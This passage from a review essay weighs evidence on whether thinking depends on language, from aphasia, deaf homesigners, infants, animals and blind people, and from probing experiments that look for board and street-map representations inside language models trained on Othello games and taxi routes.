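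The scans also suggest that reasoning isn't a single ability. Finding rules and solving patterns engaged the multiple demand network, but working through the arguments engaged other areas. Kean and colleagues think that people reason in an inner code distinct from any spoken language, as Fodor proposed. They favour a code that works like the probabilistic programs their co-author Tenenbaum uses to model human judgement. Their experiments are evidence against the idea that people use English for logic, but they didn't test what people use instead.

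### Fluent speech with poor reasoning

Fedorenko and colleagues also point to people with the opposite problem, who speak fluently but have trouble reasoning. Their examples include people with Williams syndrome and Down syndrome, two genetic conditions that usually involve some intellectual disability, as well as people with schizophrenia and certain brain injuries. If language were enough for good reasoning, these people should reason well.

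The genetic conditions are weaker evidence than the cases of aphasia. Many people with Down syndrome find grammar very difficult, although Fedorenko and colleagues consider the language of people with these conditions close to typical. Brain injuries are better evidence, because some adults lose the ability to solve problems but appear to keep full command of a language they learned long before the injury.

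This part of the evidence is also less damaging to the language-first view, since its supporters rarely say that language is enough by itself. Rothschild argues that language makes certain inferences easier. Someone could have that advantage and still lack the memory or concentration to use it.

### When reasoning suffers too

Larger studies of aphasia, however, have found that people with impaired language do worse on some reasoning tasks. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 people who had aphasia after a stroke with 23 stroke patients whose language was normal. When asked to arrange pictures so that they told a story, people with aphasia scored 35 per cent on average, against 61 per cent for the others. They also did worse at spotting what was missing from a drawing (49 against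 69 per cent), but were about as good at matching faces (81 against 84 per cent).

After adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of damage, Baldo and colleagues found a statistically significant difference only on the story task. They concluded that aphasia goes with poor reasoning in particular, not with poor performance in general. But the gaps on the first two tasks were 26 and almost 20 percentage points, so the contrast between them may be due to chance. By the test's norms, more of the people with aphasia had a serious problem with missing parts (19 per cent) than with stories (14 per cent).

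Their second experiment is more convincing. It used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people match cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The examiner says only whether each match is right, and occasionally changes the rule without warning. Among 81 stroke patients, those with aphasia worked out an average of 2.6 of the 6 rules, compared with 4.4 for the rest. Scores were related to how well people understood speech, but not to how fluently they spoke or how well they could name things. No one with the most severe comprehension problems worked out more than one rule.

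To sort cards by colour, a person has to ignore their shape and number. Lupyan and colleagues cite a related finding from 1987 by Koemeda-Lutz and colleagues, that people with aphasia had trouble seeing that things as different as cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Lupyan and colleagues think much abstract reasoning depends on picking out a single feature in this way. The word "red" could plausibly help by keeping a person's attention on colour.

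Baldo and colleagues suspect that the missing ability is inner speech. They quote Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist who had a stroke in the left hemisphere and later described "the dramatic silence that had taken residency inside my head". She could still think in pictures, but found it harder to reason through problems. On this account, patients like S.A. do well because they have lost grammar but kept the meanings of words (S.A. matched 60 of 66 spoken words to pictures) and probably some inner speech. PH was very good at reasoning about beliefs but did very badly at sorting cards.

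### Damage to the neighbours

Fedorenko, Kean and their colleagues reply that a stroke can destroy both the language areas and neighbouring areas that do other things, so aphasia and poor reasoning would often occur together even if neither caused the other. This is why neuropsychologists usually learn more from a person who has lost one ability and kept another than from a correlation across a group.

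The people in Baldo's studies fit this explanation. In the first experiment, those with aphasia had an average of 136 cubic centimetres of brain damage, and the others had 32. Adjusting for the amount of damage doesn't adjust for its location. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that language and reasoning might use distinct but overlapping networks.

The reply shows that the correlation could exist even if language played no part in reasoning, but it doesn't show that language plays no part. The best test would be to find someone who hardly understands single words but still reasons normally. Baldo and colleagues looked for such people in their own data and found none in the card-sorting study. In the story task, one person with Wernicke's aphasia, which severely affects comprehension, scored 70 per cent. They call this moderately impaired, but it is above the average for the stroke patients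 without aphasia.

The review *Inner Speech* describes an earlier study by Baldo of 107 stroke patients, in which those with aphasia did particularly badly on puzzles about relations between shapes. S.A. and G.S. took a similar pattern test and did better than most healthy people do, so even a severe loss of grammar needn't ruin this kind of reasoning.

Researchers also dispute why healthy people often reason less well while repeating syllables or other irrelevant speech. Baldo and colleagues think this suggests that inner speech normally helps people reason. Kean and colleagues object that repeating syllables mainly occupies the brain areas that control and perceive speech sounds, and that many of these experiments don't compare it with an equally difficult task that doesn't involve speech.

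The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Baldo and colleagues say explicitly that language supports reasoning but isn't indispensable to it. Kean and colleagues accept that words can help people solve problems by letting them store intermediate results, though they think digits and diagrams can do the same.

### Did language build the skill?

All these people learned to reason long before their strokes, so their cases are compatible with Lupyan and colleagues' view that a skill built with the help of language can, with practice, stop depending on it. For example, a child may need the words "seven" and "eight" to grasp exact quantities, but an adult can calculate with digits alone. Varley and colleagues had already allowed for this in 2005. But they doubted that grammar builds mathematical ability, because one can be impaired without the other even in people whose difficulties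 date from childhood.

Lupyan and colleagues also note that adults with aphasia usually have little difficulty understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, while deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language often do. One explanation is that children learn about other people's thoughts largely by being told about them, and no longer need to be told once they understand how beliefs work.

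Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the language network is already separate from the reasoning areas in young children. But they describe the network as selective for language by the age of four, when most children have been talking for years, and they say that what it does before a child learns language is an open question. Kean and colleagues say that their experiments have no bearing on how children learn to reason. To study that, researchers need people or animals that have not yet learned language or never will.

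### Infants, apes and crows

In 1985, the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested whether five-month-old babies know that a hidden object still exists. A screen swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. The researchers then put a box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In one event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the other, it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished.

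The babies looked longer at the impossible event even though they had already grown bored with that movement, so novelty can't explain the result. Critics have suggested that some babies weren't bored yet and preferred the familiar movement. But when the researchers put the box beside the screen, where it wasn't in the way, the preference disappeared. The babies seem to have kept track of the box when they couldn't see it and expected it to stop the screen. By the definition that Pezzulo and colleagues use, this is a simple world model, with a latent state and a prediction about what happens next.

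It is less clear when children start to reason by elimination, such as working out that if a toy isn't in one cup, it must be in the other. Kean and colleagues mention one study that found signs of this reasoning in infants who couldn't yet talk, and others in which children of two and a half or older failed. The older children may have needed more language, or the tasks may have demanded too much memory and self-control.

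Animals can also plan for future situations. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. Later, the apes had a few minutes to choose among suitable and unsuitable tools while the food was out of reach. They then waited in another room for an hour before returning to try for the food. They chose suitable tools, carried them out and brought them back more often than expected by chance. Some did so after waiting overnight, and some did so when they couldn't see the apparatus while choosing.

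An ape might choose a tool just because it associates that tool with food. A 2020 study by Markus Boeckle and colleagues addressed this objection with New Caledonian crows. The crows saw an apparatus with food in it. Five minutes later they could choose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that they got access to the apparatus. Different versions of the apparatus needed different tools, and the crows chose the right tool for the version they had just seen. They ignored both a small piece of food and tools that had worked on earlier tasks.

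These experiments are strong evidence that a mind can represent hidden facts and prepare for the future without language. They don't show that a mind without language could do everything people do. The crows had practised the sequence of events and had to prepare about fifteen minutes ahead, using a tool they knew. The results are compatible with Lupyan and colleagues' prediction that systems without language could match other animals.

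### The view from Chomsky's side

Watumull, who shares Chomsky's idea of language, denies in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language is for communication, or for anything else. He compares it to art, which may communicate very effectively without that being its purpose. He thinks language creates thoughts rather than expressing existing ones, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves.

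This might explain S.A.'s case even though he could barely use English, because by "language" Chomsky means an internal system that combines ideas. Such a system might survive when a person can no longer connect it to words. Varley and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that a single mechanism might handle structure in both sentences and equations, and that aphasia might cut sentences off from it while leaving equations connected.

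The scans make this harder to believe. The language network responds to the structure of sentences whether people read, hear or sign them, and Fedorenko and colleagues argue that it is what Chomsky and two co-authors once called the narrow faculty of language. The network contributes little or nothing to logic. Different kinds of reasoning also engage different brain areas, so the scans show no sign of a common mechanism. Watumull could say that thoughts are generated elsewhere in the brain, but he would then need an independent reason to call that generator language. Without one, he and Fedorenko would agree that people think in something other than words and disagree only about its name.

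### Adults and machines

There is good evidence that adults who have already learned to reason can do arithmetic, find rules, solve visual puzzles and keep track of beliefs without grammar. The evidence that they can do so without word meanings is weaker, because the patients who reasoned best generally still knew what many words meant.

The kinds of thinking most likely to depend on language are the hardest to study in people who have lost it. Researchers can give a person with severe aphasia only tasks they can explain with gestures, examples and pictures. Nobody knows whether such a person could follow an argument about inflation or spot a loophole in a contract, because presenting the problem would require language.

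Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the brain's language network produces only a shallow understanding of a sentence and passes the result to other areas that model minds, objects and places. As evidence, they report that the network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog.

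Casto and colleagues liken the network to early LLMs such as GPT-2, which had formal competence (command of the rules of a language) but little functional competence (the ability to use language to reason and get things done). This describes GPT-2 fairly, but the layout of the human brain doesn't determine what other LLMs can learn from text. The same objection applies to Riley's essay. Kean and colleagues leave open whether any capable system must separate language from logic or whether the two are separate in humans only through an accident of evolution.

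Comparing people's behaviour with that of reasoning models also doesn't settle whether people can think without language. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* reports an experiment in which 120 people and eight models chose the likelier explanation for what happened between the start and end of a short story. The models tended to write more on the problems that took people longer, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.55 after adjusting for the length of the problem. People and models evidently find some of the same problems difficult, but they could still be reasoning in quite different ways.

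Piantadosi, who co-wrote both Fedorenko's review and Kean's study, also thinks that a good enough learner might recover some human thought from text. This is consistent with both papers because people can write down what they worked out without words.

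## What language adds to a mind that already models the world

Studies of adults with aphasia can't show what language contributed while those adults were learning to think. To find out, researchers compare people who grew up with and without a shared language, give children a new word and see what changes, or occupy adults' verbal abilities with a second task. The results can be hard to interpret because a child who misses out on language also has less company and misses explanations, stories and usually school. Any of these could account for a difference in thinking.

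### Other people's beliefs

Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign. In places without schools for deaf children, some reach adulthood without learning any language. They communicate with their families through gestures they invented, which researchers call homesign. These gestures have some grammar, but their hearing relatives only partly share them and don't use them with one another.

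Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four adult homesigners in Nicaragua who had hardly been to school. They compared them with six of the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children began to create at a centre in Managua around 1980, and with eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

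The tests needed very few words. In one, participants chose the best of three plates holding one, two and four cookies. They picked the plate with four, then discovered that its cookies were ceramic. A newcomer arrived, and participants earned a small payment if they correctly predicted which plate the newcomer would choose. In the other test, a matchbox turned out to contain a key, and participants predicted whether a newcomer would pair it with something to light or something to unlock.

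A third task had a similar structure but involved no beliefs. The experimenter photographed a toy duck on a chair, laid the photograph face down, replaced the duck with a truck and asked what the photograph would show.

| Group | Average schooling | Photograph | Cookies | Matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0.5 years | 4 of 4 passed | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 10.5 years | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
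| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 0.4 years | 7 of 7 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners always predicted that the newcomer would act on what the homesigners themselves knew, and so would choose the two real cookies. They could also report what the experimenter saw from the other side of a table, and they did about as well as the other groups at working out how an object looked from there. They had a good model of the physical scene and of how it looked to other people, but apparently not of other people's mistaken beliefs about it.

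Four people are too few to be sure. If each homesigner had the same 50% chance of passing the cookie test as the Spanish speakers, all four would still fail one time in sixteen. The experimenters were also hearing people, and deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't. Gagne and Coppola admit that this could lead deaf people to overestimate what others know.

The Spanish speakers' results are harder to explain by language alone. They had a full language from birth, yet about half failed. Gagne and Coppola suspect that schooling and contact with a wide variety of people also help. These speakers came from fairly self-sufficient families and seldom had such contact. Vocabulary may matter too. Later users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, who had more verbs for thinking and knowing, did better on false-belief tasks than the first users. Five of the six first users had taken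 the same kind of test ten years earlier and had not improved. The results suggest that a shared language helps people understand false beliefs, but they don't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the conversations in which people use them.

### Counting past three

The evidence on number is stronger. Some Amazonian peoples have few or no exact number words and match large quantities only roughly, but their way of life also gives them little reason to count. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues therefore tested four homesigners who lived among people who count all the time. They may be the same four people that Gagne and Coppola tested, since their ages and sexes fit.

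These homesigners had jobs and handled money. All four recognised coins and notes and could tell which was worth more, and three did better than chance on every money task, including comparing nine 10-unit coins with a 100-unit note. They held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, but one of them held up nine when retelling a story about ten sheep.

When they had unlimited time to report how many things were on a card, the homesigners were always right about one, two or three. For larger sets they were right on 44 per cent of trials, and usually close when they were wrong. When they had to produce a matching set, they were right 33 per cent of the time for sets larger than three. Unschooled Spanish speakers scored 91 per cent and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94 per cent, because they counted. When the cards appeared too briefly for counting, the Spanish speakers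 scored 34 per cent, hardly better than the homesigners' 31 per cent.

The homesigners did know that every set has an exact size. In another task, the experimenter put objects in a box and held up fingers to show how many there were. The homesigners nearly always gave the same number when the experimenter then only stirred the objects, but never when the experimenter removed one or doubled them. In those cases, they changed their answer in the right direction on more than 90 per cent of trials. They understood that the number had changed but had no reliable way of finding the new one.

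Schooling can't explain the gap, because the Spanish speakers had none, and neither can a numerate culture, because the homesigners lived in one. It still isn't clear which part of language closes the gap. According to Discover, Spaepen suspects the count list, the fixed sequence of number words that children recite long before they know what "four" means. A count list needs no grammar beyond its order, and someone could do the same job with notches on a stick. Language may have contributed a single very useful tool here, which children get from other people along with the rest of their vocabulary.

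In a larger study, *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025) tested 153 children aged three to seven, 96 of them deaf or hard of hearing. An experimenter dropped two or three balls into a wooden elephant's head, and the children had to say whether all of them had come out of its trunk. Unexpectedly, the odds of getting both trials right were about 2.6 times as high for children with access to a language from birth as for those who gained it later. It made no difference whether the language was signed or spoken, so deafness itself isn't the cause.

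Babies and monkeys can keep track of two or three objects without number words, so this task shouldn't need them. Quam and colleagues suggest that late access to language may disrupt development more widely, including memory and attention. They adjusted for family background, which differed a lot between the groups, but did not measure working memory. The children also had to follow instructions and answer in words or signs, which may have been harder for the late learners.

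### Top, middle and bottom

Spatial words let researchers study both the lack of language and the effect of adding it. In *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues (2013) first asked five deaf children in Istanbul, who had learned neither Turkish nor a sign language, to describe short videos. The children's gestures expressed movement, such as a box going to a bus, about as often as hearing children's sentences did (65 against 59 per cent), but almost never showed where the box ended up relative to the bus (3 against 28 per cent).

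Gentner and colleagues then had 13 such children and 13 hearing children play a hiding game in which no one used spatial words. The experimenter placed a winning card on the top, middle or bottom shelf of one box, and the child had to find the winner on the same shelf of a second box. A child who guessed would be right a third of the time.

| Measure | Hearing children | Deaf children |
|---|---|---|
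| Found the winner among plain cards | 74% | 45% |
| Found it when matching patterns pointed to the wrong shelf | 54% | 42% |
| Remembered where it was in the first box | 87% | 64% |
| Found it when they had remembered correctly | 67% | 46% |

The deaf children did well when the winning card lay beside the box, so they understood the game. Gentner and colleagues had chosen hearing children who scored about as well as the deaf children on a puzzle that involved sliding shapes together in the mind, but these hearing children were eight months younger on average. The deaf children may therefore have been somewhat behind for their age in general. Gentner and colleagues say they can't make a definite causal claim, because lacking a language changes a child's experience in many ways.

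An earlier experiment avoids this problem. Jeffrey Loewenstein and Dedre Gentner played the same game with hearing preschool children in the United States. Some heard "I'm putting it at the top" and others heard "I'm putting it here". The children who heard the spatial words did much better, and still did better a few days later, when nobody used the words. By about five and a half, children did well without hearing the spatial words.

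All these children had parents who talked to them. They could all see where the card went, so the word "top" added no fact about its location. The children may have taken the word as a hint to remember the shelf, but a passing hint wouldn't easily explain the advantage days later. Of the studies of spatial language, this one gives the best evidence that words themselves can change how children represent a scene they already see.

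### A symbol for "same"

Relations are harder to notice than objects. Two apples and two shoes are both pairs of the same thing, but a young child is more likely to notice the apples and shoes than the relation they share. Gentner (2016), in *Language as cognitive tool kit*, argues that people have to learn most relational concepts and that words for relations help them do so. Christie and Gentner (2011), in *Language and Cognition in Development*, warn that many of the claims they review are disputed.

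In 2014 they published a test of this idea in which children had to match a pair such as AA with BB instead of CD. Children under four failed, even when the experimenters told them at first whether they were right. The children did better after some experience with words that drew attention to the relation.

Chimpanzees can take a version of this test. At first, only animals with language training, such as David Premack's chimpanzee Sarah, had passed. In 1997, Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen tested three chimpanzees that had learned to use arbitrary tokens but had no language training, and the animals did as well as Premack's Sarah. The researchers concluded that a token consistently linked to an abstract relation had helped. A plastic token for "same" has no grammar and involves no conversation, so this effect can't come from information conveyed through language, and it may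 not require language.

Even a token isn't necessary for matching relations. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that hooded crows could do this after training only on matching items that were alike. A symbol seems to make the relation easier to find for an animal that can already represent it.

### What a name changes

Adults already know thousands of words, so to test what a word adds, experimenters have to teach them a new one or choose materials that existing words fit better or worse. In 2007, Gary Lupyan and two colleagues asked people to learn which of two kinds of alien to approach and which to avoid. Everyone saw the same aliens and found out after each choice whether it was right. People who also learned a nonsense name for each kind learned to tell them apart faster, though the names gave them no extra information. Learning a nonverbal association with each kind didn't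 help.

In 2020, Martin Zettersten and Lupyan reported seven experiments in which people learned categories based on colours or shapes that were easy or hard to name in English. The categories had the same structure, but people learned those with easily named features faster and more accurately. Zettersten and Lupyan think this is because "it depends on red" is an easier hypothesis to form and remember than one about a pinkish purple. People may also know easily named colours better for other reasons, so the experiment with the aliens better isolates the effect of names.

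Names help very young learners too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a finding that three-month-olds form a category more readily when they hear a word with each example than when they hear a tone. Babies that young can't be getting facts from the word, but they may already treat speech as something people use to point things out. If so, the benefit comes partly from their experience of being with other people.

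A word can even affect whether someone sees an object. In 2013, Lupyan and Emily Ward showed a picture to one eye and flashing patterns to the other, which keeps the picture out of awareness for a while. People had to say whether they saw anything. Hearing the right word first, such as "pumpkin" for a picture of a pumpkin, made them better at detecting the picture, and a wrong word made them worse. The benefit depended on how well the object's shape fitted the word, which suggests that the word affected vision and didn't just make people readier to say yes. This fits a simple account of prediction, in which someone who expects a pumpkin needs less evidence to see one. The experiment doesn't show that only words can guide perception this way, since a picture or a sound might have a similar effect.

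Describing a face can also make people worse at recognising it later, an effect called verbal overshadowing. According to Xie and Alanwar, recognition fell by only 4 percentage points across 31 laboratories when people described the face straight after seeing it on video. It fell by 16 points across 22 laboratories when they waited 20 minutes first, as in one of the original experiments. "Brown hair, thin nose" fits many faces, and people who remember the description may lose some of the detail that distinguished the face they saw. Language helps people pick out a feature and keep it in mind, but this is less useful when a task depends on detail that words leave out.

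### When the words are busy

If people use words to think, a competing verbal task should make thinking harder. Lupyan tested this in 2009 by asking adults to pick the odd one out of several objects while they rehearsed verbal material. They did worse when they had to attend to one feature, such as colour or size, and ignore the rest, but they could still group things that belong together in everyday life. A visual and spatial task did not have this selective effect. Lupyan and colleagues take this as evidence that interfering with language makes it harder to learn rules and attend to single dimensions. They compare the effect to the trouble people with aphasia have in seeing what cherries and bricks have in common.

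The visual task partly addresses Kean and colleagues' complaint that many such experiments lack a proper comparison. But rehearsing words also takes up memory for sounds, which people may use to hold on to a rule they found by other means. The experiment therefore supports a role for words in keeping a rule active, but it doesn't show that people work the rule out in words.

Other tasks give similar results. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Xie and Alanwar report that Russian speakers tell two blues apart faster when the words for them differ. The advantage disappears when they do a verbal task at the same time, but not when they do a spatial one. English speakers also become less exact about quantities when interference stops them from using number words. In both cases, people can still see the colours or estimate the quantities, but they lose the extra precision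 that words provided. That loss is hard to explain if words had permanently altered what they perceive. However, several attempts to repeat a related study, which found stronger colour-word effects in the right half of the visual field, have failed.

These experiments have an advantage over studies of deprivation because the adults lose only the use of words, and only for a few minutes. They keep everything they have learned from conversation and school, so any effect must come from using language at the time. That effect may be too small and brief to explain much of human intelligence.

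### Colour without sight

People born blind show what language can add when a sense is missing. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 of them to sort and compare animals by appearance. Their answers largely matched sighted people's on size, shape and skin texture, and differed most on colour.

This is odd if blind people just remember what others tell them, because colour is the easiest of these to put into words. Anyone can say that elephants are grey, but few people describe the outline of a rhinoceros. The pattern of answers suggested that blind people had worked out much of what they knew. They might infer, for example, that a bat feels like other mammals and is shaped like a bird. They had learned through language what kind of animal it was and how it lived, and they used a model of animals to fill in the rest.

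Blind people's knowledge of colour has more structure than a list of facts. In a later study by Kim, Bedny and others, blind people were less likely than sighted people to call bananas yellow. But both groups said that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and gave similar reasons. They expected the same pattern among objects the researchers had made up. The blind participants understood what colour depends on and what people use it for, including why every stop sign should be the same colour.

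In this case the benefit comes mainly from the information in language. Blind people can't have learned about colour by touch, so they must have learned about it from others. But they also know a great deal about surfaces, shapes and animals through their other senses. Their success therefore shows that words can extend a world model well beyond what its owner has perceived, but not that words could have built the whole model. Xie and Alanwar mention that a language model trained only on text recovers part of the same knowledge of appearance, so the possibility that words alone could build a world model is worth taking seriously.

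### From a sentence to a situation

If words guide an existing world model, the brain needs a way to get from the words to the model. Casto and colleagues call this step export, in which the language network passes its shallow understanding of a sentence to regions that model the situation. By "shallow" they mean that this understanding comes only from patterns in how people use language, though it is still fairly abstract, since it stays similar when a sentence is paraphrased or translated.

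One of their examples is "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another." The language network can work out who moved what, and where. But a reader needs to know about glue and wood to picture how he did it, perhaps by scraping the glue off with a knife or pressing the two pieces together. On this proposal, a reader who doesn't picture this has understood the sentence, but not deeply.

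Part of their case is that the network responds as strongly to well-formed nonsense about green ideas as it does to sensible sentences. They think it has to respond to sentences whether or not they are plausible, because otherwise people couldn't use language to tell one another anything surprising. But a scan measures how active a region is, and a region could be equally active for two sentences while representing them quite differently. The men with severe aphasia are better evidence, because they had lost much of their language but could still judge whether a pictured event was plausible.

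The best evidence for export concerns beliefs. A region called the right temporo-parietal junction responds when people read about what a character thinks, even if nobody asks them about it. It also responds to silent films that call for the same kind of understanding, so it isn't a language area. It doesn't respond strongly to a logically similar story about a physical representation, such as an outdated photograph. The Nicaraguan homesigners also did better with photographs than with beliefs, but we can't tell from their results whether this region was the reason.

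Casto and colleagues report some evidence that brain areas for physical reasoning respond to verbal problems about objects, and early signs that areas for navigation respond to passages about places. Based on what is known about vision, they also predict that three different scene areas should respond to vivid descriptions of a room's shape, an open doorway, and someone getting their bearings outside a subway station, respectively. They ask whether the brain's face area would respond to John Steinbeck's description of a man's cheekbones and teeth in *The Grapes of Wrath*.

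Under the proposal, export should be more likely when a passage is long, because the language network handles only short stretches at a time. It should also be more likely when the reader knows or cares about the subject, so a patient should process a doctor's account of a treatment more deeply after being diagnosed with the disease. Difficult grammar, time pressure or a weak command of the language should make export less likely. Casto and colleagues don't know whether the network sends each meaning only to the relevant region or to all of them at once, and no single method of measuring human brain activity can yet distinguish these possibilities.

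They set a high standard for evidence. The region should have a specific function, researchers should locate it separately in each person, and language should raise its activity above the resting level. Much of the earlier research falls short. In a well-known 2004 study, reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated parts of the motor cortex at or near those that move the mouth, arm and leg. Many researchers took such results to mean that people understand action words by simulating the action. Some findings in this field depended heavily on the task, and others failed to replicate. One study found that people can understand descriptions of motion without activating the brain's visual motion areas.

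Casto and colleagues acknowledge that there is strong evidence of export to very few systems. They add that activity outside the language network wouldn't prove deep understanding, since a reader might try to picture a scene and fail. A more serious problem is that researchers have no agreed way to measure from someone's behaviour how deeply they have understood a sentence. Without one, if the motion areas stayed inactive while a person read about a rolling ball, researchers couldn't tell whether the proposal was wrong or the person had understood the sentence only superficially.

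## What experiments find inside language models

A neural network is easier to examine than a brain because researchers can read every number inside it, change any of them and rerun it repeatedly. This lets them check whether a network that learned only to predict sequences has also built a model of the world those sequences describe. Most of these experiments use a small world, such as a board game or a street grid, so that the researchers always know its true state.

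### Probes, edits and detours

As a network processes a sequence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the network's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from that activity, such as whether a certain square on a board is empty, and then test on new sequences. A linear probe only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so if it succeeds, the network must store the fact in a fairly simple form. A nonlinear probe can read more complicated codes, but it might compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the network. To check for this problem, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

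A successful probe shows that the network's internal activity contains the information, but the network may not be using it. Researchers can test this by changing the activity until the probe reads a different state, then letting the network finish its prediction. If the prediction fits the new state, the network was using that information.

The third method is to test only a model's behaviour in situations that its training data rarely covered. A program that has memorised common routes may give the same directions as one that has learned the street map until a road closes.

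### A board that nobody described

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

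Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares the players had chosen. The lists didn't show which squares were next to each other or which discs had changed colour, so the network would have to infer the state of the board.

Othello-GPT's first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this. The researchers picked one of Othello's four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, and that copy still made illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

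They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives each probe's error rate in its best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. For example, they might change the disc on square E6 from white to black by adjusting the activity in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified it as black. They had to repeat the edit in several layers, because later layers also use information that the first edit hadn't changed. If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal ones were missing. After the edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they scored its original predictions against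 the edited board.

The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The network can't have memorised the right moves for these boards, since no game in its training data could have led to them.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board in a complicated way, because linear probes couldn't decode it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe with fixed weights for "black" is bound to do badly. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

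Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activity in each layer to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, which left 0.10 errors per board. The code also suits the task. The rules are the same for both players, so the network can use one procedure on every turn.

The network seems to use shortcuts alongside its model of the board. From about the middle of the game, it often settles on the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Few squares are empty by then, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough to find the legal moves. Editing the network's model of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it still uses that model.

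The finding also holds in larger models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. Using a method that needs no labelled examples, they matched the models' internal representations to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Because all seven models were trained on Othello games, the result shows that a language model can build a world model from sequences, but not that the LLMs people use have built one from ordinary text.

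### Valid directions, impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that predicting legal moves is a much weaker test of a world model than it looks. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that knows nothing about the board and picks columns at random would still make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

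Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. They turned each journey into a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The researchers trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if some streets were slower, and a third on random routes.

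All three networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Probes identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers then tested the networks beyond the next turn. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different roads and have the same destination can continue along the same routes, so a network with a coherent map should treat them alike. On this test, where a perfect score is 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50.

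They also tried to draw a map from the third network's routes. It had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers passing over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

Finally, they forced the taxis to detour by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones. The table shows the share of journeys that remained valid.

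| Share of turns replaced | Shortest routes, random detours | Random wandering, random detours | Random wandering, worst detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% | 51% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced some turns with the legal turn that the network rated least likely. The network trained on shortest routes was excellent at its original task, but its performance collapsed when they changed one turn in ten. The network trained on random routes performed well until they changed most of its turns, which is surprising given how bad its map was.

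### The map was there after all

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, explained this by examining the activity inside the network that had learned from random wandering, where they found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the intersection from this activity at least nine times out of ten. From the activity for an intersection and a turn, probes could also predict the next intersection 89 per cent of the time, even at intersections the probes hadn't been trained on.

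An experiment they call teleportation showed that the network used these representations. Suppose a taxi is at a corner where it has to go north to reach its destination. The researchers subtracted the list of numbers for that corner and added the list for another corner, where the taxi would have to go east. The network chose the direction that suited the new corner in 93 per cent of 200 such cases. When they added the numbers for a random intersection instead, it did so in 8 per cent.

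The network also has a pattern of activity that represents the direction of the destination, typically to within about 18 degrees. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this pattern, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

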